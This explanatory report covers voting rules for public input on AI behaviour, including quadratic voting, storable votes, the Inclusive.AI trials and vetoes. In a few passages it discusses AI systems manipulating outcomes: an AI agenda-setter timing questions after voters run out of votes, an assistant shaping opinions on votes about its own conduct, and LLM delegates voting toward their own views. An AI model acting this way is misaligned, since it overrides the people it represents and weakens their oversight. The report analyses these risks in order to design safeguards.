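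The options were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions. In a longer version of the study, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) say they took their first list from the research literature and revised it after a pilot, dropping technical options such as "context-aware adaptation". Participants in the main experiment could not add their own options.

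Four tokens gave a participant two votes for an option under quadratic voting, and four votes under the other rule, weighted voting. Under each rule, participants in one group had equal numbers of tokens. In the other group, 20% of people held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

With this unequal split, each person in the favoured fifth has 16 times as many tokens as each person outside it. If everyone divides their tokens in the same proportions, the favoured fifth casts 80% of the votes under weighted voting but 50% under quadratic voting, because the square root reduces each member's advantage from 16 times to four times.

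### An AI's account of a political debate

The table shows the average percentage of their tokens that participants put on each option. The rows do not add up to 100%, perhaps because some people left tokens unused.

| Rule and tokens | People | Keep the model | More facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
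| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

The four options rank in the same order in every group. Sharma and colleagues state in their summary that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but they report no test of whether the voting rule changed how people divided their tokens. They also suggest that people with more tokens narrowed the gap between the feedback and emotion options. These averages cannot show that, because they weight every participant equally regardless of tokens held.

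Political party may have made some difference. Republicans put less weight on facts than Democrats did (p = 0.084) and more on user feedback (p = 0.054). The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if there were really none, and neither result is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. With only about 25 Republicans, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or exaggerated a small one.

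Participants liked the process under every rule, with average ratings from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5. The group with both quadratic voting and equal tokens gave the lowest rating. But participants worried less about the distribution of voting power leading to unexpected outcomes if they had quadratic voting (by 0.48 points, p = 0.013) or equal tokens (by 0.40 points, p = 0.038). Combining the two had a further effect of 1.15 points.

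The survey also included questions based on Varieties of Democracy, a set of measures of how democratic countries are. People with equal tokens scored 0.81 points higher on political equality. Sharma and colleagues reproduce the two statements behind this score, which are that wealthy people have no more political influence than ordinary citizens and that all ethnic and religious groups have equal rights and influence. The result is hard to interpret because neither statement mentions the vote, so participants may have been thinking of their country instead of the website.

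### Stereotypes in generated images

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same two rules and two ways of distributing tokens with 177 people from groups that AI developers often overlook. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes decisions through votes on a blockchain.) The first round had 102 participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States.

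Participants considered how OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, should respond to the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". It tended to draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. Some in the first round said the picture was accurate because nearly all the nurses in their country were women. Others wanted several versions to choose from.

The options for the vote came from such discussions: keep the current model, use more information about the user, track and apply users' preferences, or add flags or tags to requests.

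| Round, rule and tokens | People | Keep the model | User information | Track preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| 1, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| 1, weighted, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| 1, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| 2, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
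| 2, weighted, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| 2, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

This time Sharma and colleagues tested whether the rule affected how people divided their tokens. It did in the first round (p ≈ 0.02), where people with quadratic voting put 11 percentage points less on using more information about the user. About half of that difference went to other options, and the rest was left unallocated. There is no obvious theoretical reason why quadratic voting would turn people against that option in particular. The rule's effect was no longer significant when the analysis let it vary with how the tokens were distributed (p = 0.11), and there was no significant difference in the second round (p ≈ 0.37).

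In the first round, tracking preferences had the highest average share in every group. In the second, flags or tags had the highest average share in every group except the one with weighted voting and unequal tokens. Sharma and colleagues describe the effect of unequal tokens in that round as significant, but the p-value was 0.08.

People rated quadratic voting 0.39 points higher than weighted voting for fairness (p = 0.037). One participant called it one of the fairest ways of making a decision they had experienced. But people with quadratic voting gave the process lower scores for participatory democracy and civil liberties, and these differences were about as statistically reliable. With 23 ratings to compare, about one would probably look significant by chance.

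The evidence for equal tokens is stronger. People who had them were almost a point less worried about unexpected outcomes (p below 0.001), which agrees with the experiment on political video. People with both quadratic voting and equal tokens were also especially likely to feel that the voting method gave them a meaningful voice. But each participant saw only one rule, whereas the groups in Goeree and Zhang's laboratory experiment compared two rules and chose between them.

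### 177, 183 or 235 participants

Descriptions of the image experiment give different numbers of participants. The team's project report (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, *Inclusive.AI*) gives 183, with the same 102 people in the first round but 81 instead of 75 in the second. The University of Illinois' project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, and the abstract of a 2023 talk (Sharma, *Inclusive.AI*) both give 235. The larger figure may include people from a pilot, but adding the pilot's 56 participants to the 183 would make 239.

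The six people missing from the 2026 paper could matter a little. The paper's satisfaction scores and its result for fairness are identical to those in the project report, so they probably still describe the larger sample, but the token shares for the second round add up to 75 people.

The descriptions also use different names for the rule that the team compared with quadratic voting. The project report calls it a "simple preferential vote (ranking)" in one place and "weighted ranking" in another. The 2026 paper labels it "ranked" in its tables but explains that people could split their voting power among the options in any proportion. A plain ranking would not record those proportions, so the rule must have been weighted voting. The distinction matters because weighted voting, like quadratic voting, lets people show how strongly they feel.

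### Did the minority gain anything?

Sharma describes the aim as balancing "majority rule and minority protection" in Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. The 2026 paper states that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one vote per person would have. The results cannot support this claim because no group in either experiment voted with one vote per person.

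Quadratic voting can make it harder than weighted voting does for a minority with strong preferences to win. Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each. Three care only about option A, while seven dislike A and divide their tokens equally among B, C and D. Under weighted voting, A wins with 300 votes against about 233 for each of the others. Under quadratic voting, A gets 30 votes and the others get about 40 each, because spreading tokens across several options gives a person more votes in total. If the seven all put their tokens on B instead, B would win under either rule.

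The experiments also did not let participants give up influence on one decision to gain it on another. Each vote was a single decision with four options, and leftover tokens could not be used later. A participant who cared intensely about stereotypes therefore had the same influence as one who hardly cared, if both had the same number of tokens and used them all.

The image experiment also did not put the two groups of participants in conflict. They voted in separate rounds, so sighted people never outvoted a blind participant. The three proposed changes would all have tailored images to the user or the request, so participants did not have to settle what DALL·E should draw when it knows nothing about the user, the question on which one side would have to lose.

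Sharma and colleagues did not separately measure how much each outcome mattered to participants, so we can't calculate whether either rule increased welfare. Participants also voted only once, and a second vote might have shown whether people who lost the first would get their way later. OpenAI also learned from the grant programme that people's views on such questions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single vote may not reliably predict what the same people would choose a week later.

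Another team in the programme, Collective Dialogues, encountered the kind of minority that vote budgets are meant to help. According to OpenAI, each of its sessions included a few people who felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced rules that they strongly disagreed with. The team looked for guidelines that different political groups could all support, and did not try a vote budget. In its sessions with Americans, every guideline it produced had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. Such broad agreement can still leave out a small group spread across all three.

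Sharma's team later sought money for a second phase. According to Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI*, the plan for that phase was to test a form of quadratic voting that favours proposals with support from diverse groups.

Some participants in the image experiment doubted that developers would act on their votes, citing commercial pressure or the chance that developers might see meeting disabled people's needs as too much work. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a new team to collect public views and build them into its models. It described this as a plan and did not mention any change to DALL·E or GPT-4 resulting from the votes on Inclusive.AI.

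## How vote budgets could work over a long series of AI decisions

The people who voted through Inclusive.AI made one decision each. A shared AI may make thousands, and its developer could avoid holding a vote on each one by asking people once how much weight they give to different considerations. The charity that ranks recipients of aid, for example, could average its participants' weights for distance and household size and let the software score every recipient with those averages. This takes little effort and is consistent, but because the weights stay the same, the software can override the same minority in every decision.

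### Averaging people's weights

Researchers proposed this kind of averaging for self-driving cars, using answers from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined how the averaging would treat a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow on a chart, with the weight on distance along one axis and the weight on household size along the other. Doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking, so only the arrow's direction matters. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree about which of two recipients should come first.

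The table shows what their model implies for a 30% minority if people report their weights honestly and the recipients are spread evenly in all directions on the chart.

| Angle between the groups' arrows | Pairs of recipients in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when it disagrees most.

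Dishonest reports make this worse. With a minority of 30%, the majority can cancel the minority's strongest possible pull by tilting its own reported arrow about 25 degrees away from the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its report. For a minority of this size, an equilibrium exists if the groups' true arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart. At wider angles, at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

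The charity could use the median of each weight instead of the average. In this model, that removes the reason to exaggerate, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The charity could also draw one person at random and use that person's weights, which gives people no reason to lie and gives each group proportional influence on average. But with a single draw, the minority has a 30% chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. A new draw for each decision would even this out, but the minority would win at random instead of on the decisions it cares about most.

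### A fixed rule that gives each group its share

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found a fixed rule without this bias towards the majority. Their "angular mean" is the arrow with the smallest total of squared angles to everyone's arrows. If the groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority has 30% of the people, the angular mean lies 27 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 27/90, or 30%, of the disputes. It wins 30% at any other angle too. They also prove that, for any number of groups, each group will agree over the long run with the ranking of a share of all pairs at least as large as its share of the people. No fixed rule can guarantee this within every separate ranking, but the shortfall shrinks as the rankings get longer.

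The guarantee is weak for small groups. It ensures that a group with 5% of the people agrees with the ranking on only 5% of pairs, while a coin toss would match anyone's preferences on half. Baharav and colleagues tested several rules on the weights of 404 people from a study of kidney allocation. In the full data, people's weights were similar enough for every rule to do well. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-served person agreed with the ranking from ordinary averaging on fewer than one pair in a thousand. The angular mean raised this above the person's proportional share of 1/404, but it stayed below 1%. A more flexible rule achieved about 19%. It works much like a small vote budget, reducing people's influence as they get their way within a ranking.

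The compromise can also be odd. Suppose 70% of participants want to serve the nearest recipients first, 30% want to serve the farthest first, and nobody cares about household size. The angular mean then gives more weight to household size than to distance, because a rule based on distance alone would favor the same group every time. The minority wins its 30% of the disputes, but household size, which neither group cares about, largely determines which ones.

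The rule counts only the direction of each arrow, not how much people have at stake. Villagers who might go hungry count the same as donors with a mild opinion about fuel costs. The rule does tend to favour the minority when the minority's weights put two recipients' scores much further apart than the majority's weights do. But nobody can give up influence over this ranking to gain more over another decision.

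With a fixed rule, people also don't have to guess where their opponents will use their votes. But Baharav and colleagues assume that everyone's true weights are already known. If people had to report their weights, the majority could exaggerate here too. In the 90-degree example, the majority could cancel an honest minority's influence by tilting its own arrow about 39 degrees.

### How many decisions a minority can win

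A vote budget lets people choose which decisions to try to win. Suppose a minority with a share m of the population opposes everyone else on K decisions. Its members spend their whole budget on the same j decisions, while the majority spreads its budget evenly over all K.

If everyone has K storable votes, each minority member can cast K/j votes on each chosen decision, and each majority member casts one. The minority wins if mK/j is greater than 1 − m, which means that

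j < K × m/(1 − m).

Under quadratic voting, concentrating the budget on j decisions multiplies a person's votes on each of them by only √(K/j). The minority therefore wins if

j < K × (m/(1 − m))².

| Minority | Decisions | Most it can win, storable votes | Most it can win, quadratic voting | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 100 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 52 | 2 | 50 |
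| 30% | 1,000 | 428 | 183 | 300 |

Storable votes can give the minority more than its proportional share because the majority uses some of its votes on decisions that it loses. A small minority can win only by concentrating its votes on a few decisions, and quadratic voting gives it fewer votes in total when it does. To win even one of K decisions under quadratic voting, the minority must make up more than 1/(√K + 1) of the population, which is about 24% for ten decisions, 9% for 100 and 3% for 1,000. Under storable votes, the corresponding figures are about 9%, 1% and 0.1%.

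### If the majority concentrates too

These limits assume that the majority does not respond. Suppose 100 people have ten storable votes each for ten decisions. The 70 people in the majority spread their votes evenly, putting 70 on each decision, while the 30 in the minority put 75 on each of four decisions. If the majority moves six more votes to each of those four, it wins all ten. The minority would be safer aiming for fewer victories. If it put all 300 of its votes on one decision, the majority would have to move 231 votes there to win it.

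The 70 people can block the 30 more easily under quadratic voting. With ten credits each, the 30 can cast about 95 votes on a single decision. The 70 can outvote them if each spends about 1.84 credits instead of one.

A united majority loses nothing by using its votes to block a minority on one topic, because the minority has no votes left for the other decisions. But people who agree about abortion may disagree about immigration or religious education, and blocking a minority on one topic leaves them fewer votes for their own disputes over the others. A budget therefore protects a minority better when the list includes decisions that divide the majority.

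If the majority is united on everything, the minority has to be unpredictable. Casella and colleagues cite a solution by Roberson for two groups that are each perfectly coordinated and care equally about every decision. A minority of 30% gives up on about 57% of the decisions, chosen at random, and has an even chance on the rest, so it wins about 21% overall. In general, the minority's expected share is half the storable-vote limit, so a minority of 5% wins about 26 decisions in 1,000. In laboratory experiments, minorities of between a third and two fifths of each committee won 24% to 33% of the decisions. Many majority members did not spread their votes evenly, and some seemed to be guessing which decisions the minority would put its votes on.

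### Policies or single answers

A chatbot gives too many answers for people to vote on each one. The Americans who filled in Quarfoot and colleagues' quadratic ballot spent about 13 seconds on each proposal. At that pace, voting on 1,000 decisions would take more than three and a half hours, with no time to read about any of them. Voting on policies, such as whether the assistant should give its own opinion on abortion, takes less time and lets people see what they are choosing. But a group has to be larger to win anything when there are fewer policies on the ballot.

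Software could vote on single answers instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes training a small model of each participant's preferences from their choices between pairs of answers. When someone asks a question, the AI drafts several answers, a jury of these models ranks them, and a voting rule determines the winner. Freedman tested this with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases. With a mixed jury, they did so on only one of three questions. The choice of voting rule may therefore matter most when the population is divided.

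Freedman's jurors are models that submit only rankings, so a juror with a strong preference on a question has no more influence than one with a weak preference. A vote budget could change this by giving each model a limited number of votes to spread over thousands of answers.

Many important choices come before the AI answers anything. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists several on which the public could have a say, including whether to use AI for a task at all, what data to collect and what to reward in training. A minority may care most about one of these. If the villagers mainly object to software ranking them at all, extra votes on how it weighs distance will not help them much.

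### When the AI writes the agenda

With so many decisions to prepare, the organisers may have the AI write the options. Freedman regards this division of work as a safeguard, because an AI with bad aims can propose answers but not choose the winner. But the jury can't choose an answer that the AI hasn't drafted. If every draft on a religious question is secular, a religious minority can spend its whole budget and still get a secular answer. This could happen even if the AI has no bad aims, since an AI trained to please most users may rarely produce drafts that only a minority would like.

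Language models also tend to produce clusters of similar answers. With storable votes, people who like two near-copies would have to agree on one or split their votes. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest options one at a time, because adding a near-copy does not change the result. But that method does not let people show how much they care.

An AI that also ran the voting would have information that the student chairs in Casella's experiment lacked, such as how many votes each person had left. It could raise a question just after the people who cared about it had run out of votes. The organisers could prevent this by hiding people's vote balances from the system that sets the order, or by drawing the order at random. They could also let any group above a certain size add its own options, which Inclusive.AI did not do. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that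 a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight different groups should have at each stage of development. The same council could approve the list of decisions.

### Letting software spend the budget

People who can't follow a thousand decisions could let software vote for them. To spend a vote budget well, the software would have to estimate how much each outcome matters to a person, as well as which side they are on. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared two tasks similar to these, using four language models and 100 invented American voters. As "delegates", the models predicted how each person would vote. As "trustees", they estimated how much the person would benefit from each outcome in the short and long term, and voted for the option with the higher total.

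On contested policies, the trustees' votes moved towards the models' own opinions. OpenAI's GPT-4o voted for its own default position 63% of the time as a delegate, but 83% as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. Support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average across the models. The shift was especially large for Republican and low-income voters. On questions where experts largely agree, such as whether to limit carbon emissions, the trustees' votes moved closer to expert opinion.

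These models are now old and the voters were not real, so the figures may not apply to current systems. But the risk is greater with a vote budget than with single votes, because if a minority disagrees with the model, its software could spend votes saved over years on the wrong side.

Complex ballots may also cause problems. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI made less consistent choices on complex ballots than on simple ones. The outcomes were more robust under proportional methods such as equal shares, which divides the available money equally among voters and lets a project's supporters pay for it together. This robustness was particularly useful when AI stood in for people likely to abstain.

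Delegation can also concentrate power. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that if people can pass their votes to AI agents, one capable agent could collect many people's votes. It cites experiments by Campbell and colleagues in which people delegated their votes two to three times as often as theory predicted, and groups did worse than if everyone had voted. If one company's agent spent the budgets of both the majority and the minority, it could use the minority's plans to coordinate the majority's response.

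It would be safer to let people decide for themselves how strongly they feel about an issue. Software could predict which side each person would take and cast their regular votes, while each person chose the few topics on which to use their bonus votes.

### Budgets for people or for moral views

The organisers could also give the budgets to moral views. Philosophers have proposed dealing with disagreement about ethics through a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its support.

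Delegates can coordinate better than separate voters. Suppose the 30 people in the earlier minority have six different priorities among the ten decisions, with five people sharing each priority, and everyone puts all ten of their votes on their own. The minority then has 50 votes on each of those six decisions and loses all six to the majority's 70 votes on each. A delegate with all 300 votes could put 75 on each of four of them and win those four. But the people who cared most about the other two would get nothing, and might have had no say in which decisions the delegate chose.

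Someone would also have to decide which views to represent and who holds each one. A person may agree with one group about abortion and another about immigration. A view held by 2% of the population might have no delegate in a parliament of 20. Personal budgets avoid these decisions, although scattered voters may get less out of their budgets.

### Priorities that change

Over a long series of decisions, people's priorities will change. Freedman imagines an AI built in 1956 that still applies its makers' values. To keep up, Freedman's system regularly recruits new jurors and drops those who have served longest. Keeping jurors for longer gives a larger jury but older opinions. If the population's values shift by at most δ per period, using jurors from the last ω periods adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. This limit is 2δ for five periods and 4.5δ for ten.

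Saved votes don't go out of date in the same way, because people don't commit them to a topic until they use them. Someone who saved votes for a dispute about immigration can use them on something else.

A harder problem is that the AI itself can change what people care about. An assistant that talks to millions of people about abortion can make them care more or less about it, and so affect a vote on how the assistant should discuss it. Under a vote budget, votes reflect how strongly people feel when they vote, whatever caused the feeling. The developer can't just disregard feelings that the assistant has influenced, because people also learn from conversations, and a ballot doesn't show whether someone has learned something or been manipulated. But the developer could survey people before and after a change to the assistant, compare users with non-users, and stop the assistant from giving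 advice on votes about its own behaviour.

### The power to block

A minority that fears one particular outcome may prefer a veto to a vote budget. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a society could rule out unacceptable options before the final choice. Under the paper's basic rule, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and rank it low enough. A group with 30% of the people must prefer more than 70% of the options to the one it wants to block. When there are many options, each group can therefore rule out a share of them roughly equal to its share of the population.

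Dong and colleagues show that this rule is equivalent to giving everyone the same budget for excluding options. An option is excluded once people have together contributed the full amount required. Those who want to keep the option cannot use their budgets to bring it back.

Their approval-weighted version of the veto compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option. A minority with a share m can then block up to m/(1 − m) of the options, or about 43% for a minority of 30%, even if everyone else approves of them. The same fraction limits the minority's victories under storable votes, but the majority can prevent those victories by moving its votes, whereas it cannot override the veto.

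Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 319 sets of AI answers that people had ranked. In 50 sets, simple majority approval accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto rule. In 52, the basic veto rule accepted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved of. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake. These tests assume that people state their opinions honestly.

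Vetoes are much less useful for yes-or-no decisions. With only two options, the basic rule gives no power to any group smaller than half, because its members can prefer only one option to the one they want to block. Under the approval-weighted rule, a minority of 40% could block the majority's choice, but the majority could also block the minority's, leaving no option to choose. Casella and colleagues make a similar objection to ordinary vetoes and supermajority requirements. If the same 60% always face the same 40%, nobody can decide anything. The AI still has to act in the meantime, so it keeps its existing behaviour, and whoever set that behaviour gets their way.

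The protection also depends on who writes the list of options. Suppose the AI adds ten absurd options, which everyone ranks last, to a list of ten serious ones. A minority of 30% can then block only absurd options under either rule.

### Rights, and minorities that want to do harm

A vote budget can let a minority win sometimes, but it doesn't guarantee any particular protection. A religious group that wants the assistant not to mock its faith would have to spend votes every time the question came up, and would have fewer left for everything else. Members of the majority would get the same respect without spending any votes. A right would protect the group without a vote, but somebody would have to decide in advance which interests deserve one. Budgets are more suitable for disagreements in which either side could lose without suffering a serious wrong, such as how much household size should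 matter.

An intense minority may also want to harm other people. Suppose 100 people vote on 100 decisions, and ten of them want the charity to put a small ethnic group last in the queue. Three of the voters belong to that group, and the other 87 mildly oppose the proposal. Each voter has 100 storable votes, so the ten can cast 1,000 for the proposal and the three can cast 300 against it. If the other 87 cast one vote each, the proposal passes by 1,000 to 387. They would have to cast an average of just over eight votes each to stop it.

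Under quadratic voting with 100 credits each, the ten can cast only 100 votes in total. The three cast 30 and the others 87, so the proposal fails by 117 to 100. Each extra vote on a proposal takes more credits than the last, which is why small minorities win so rarely, and it also makes it harder for them to do harm. But if two of the 87 changed sides and spent all their credits on the proposal, it would pass by 120 to 115. Neither rule reliably stops such proposals, so the charity would have to rule them out before the voting starts.
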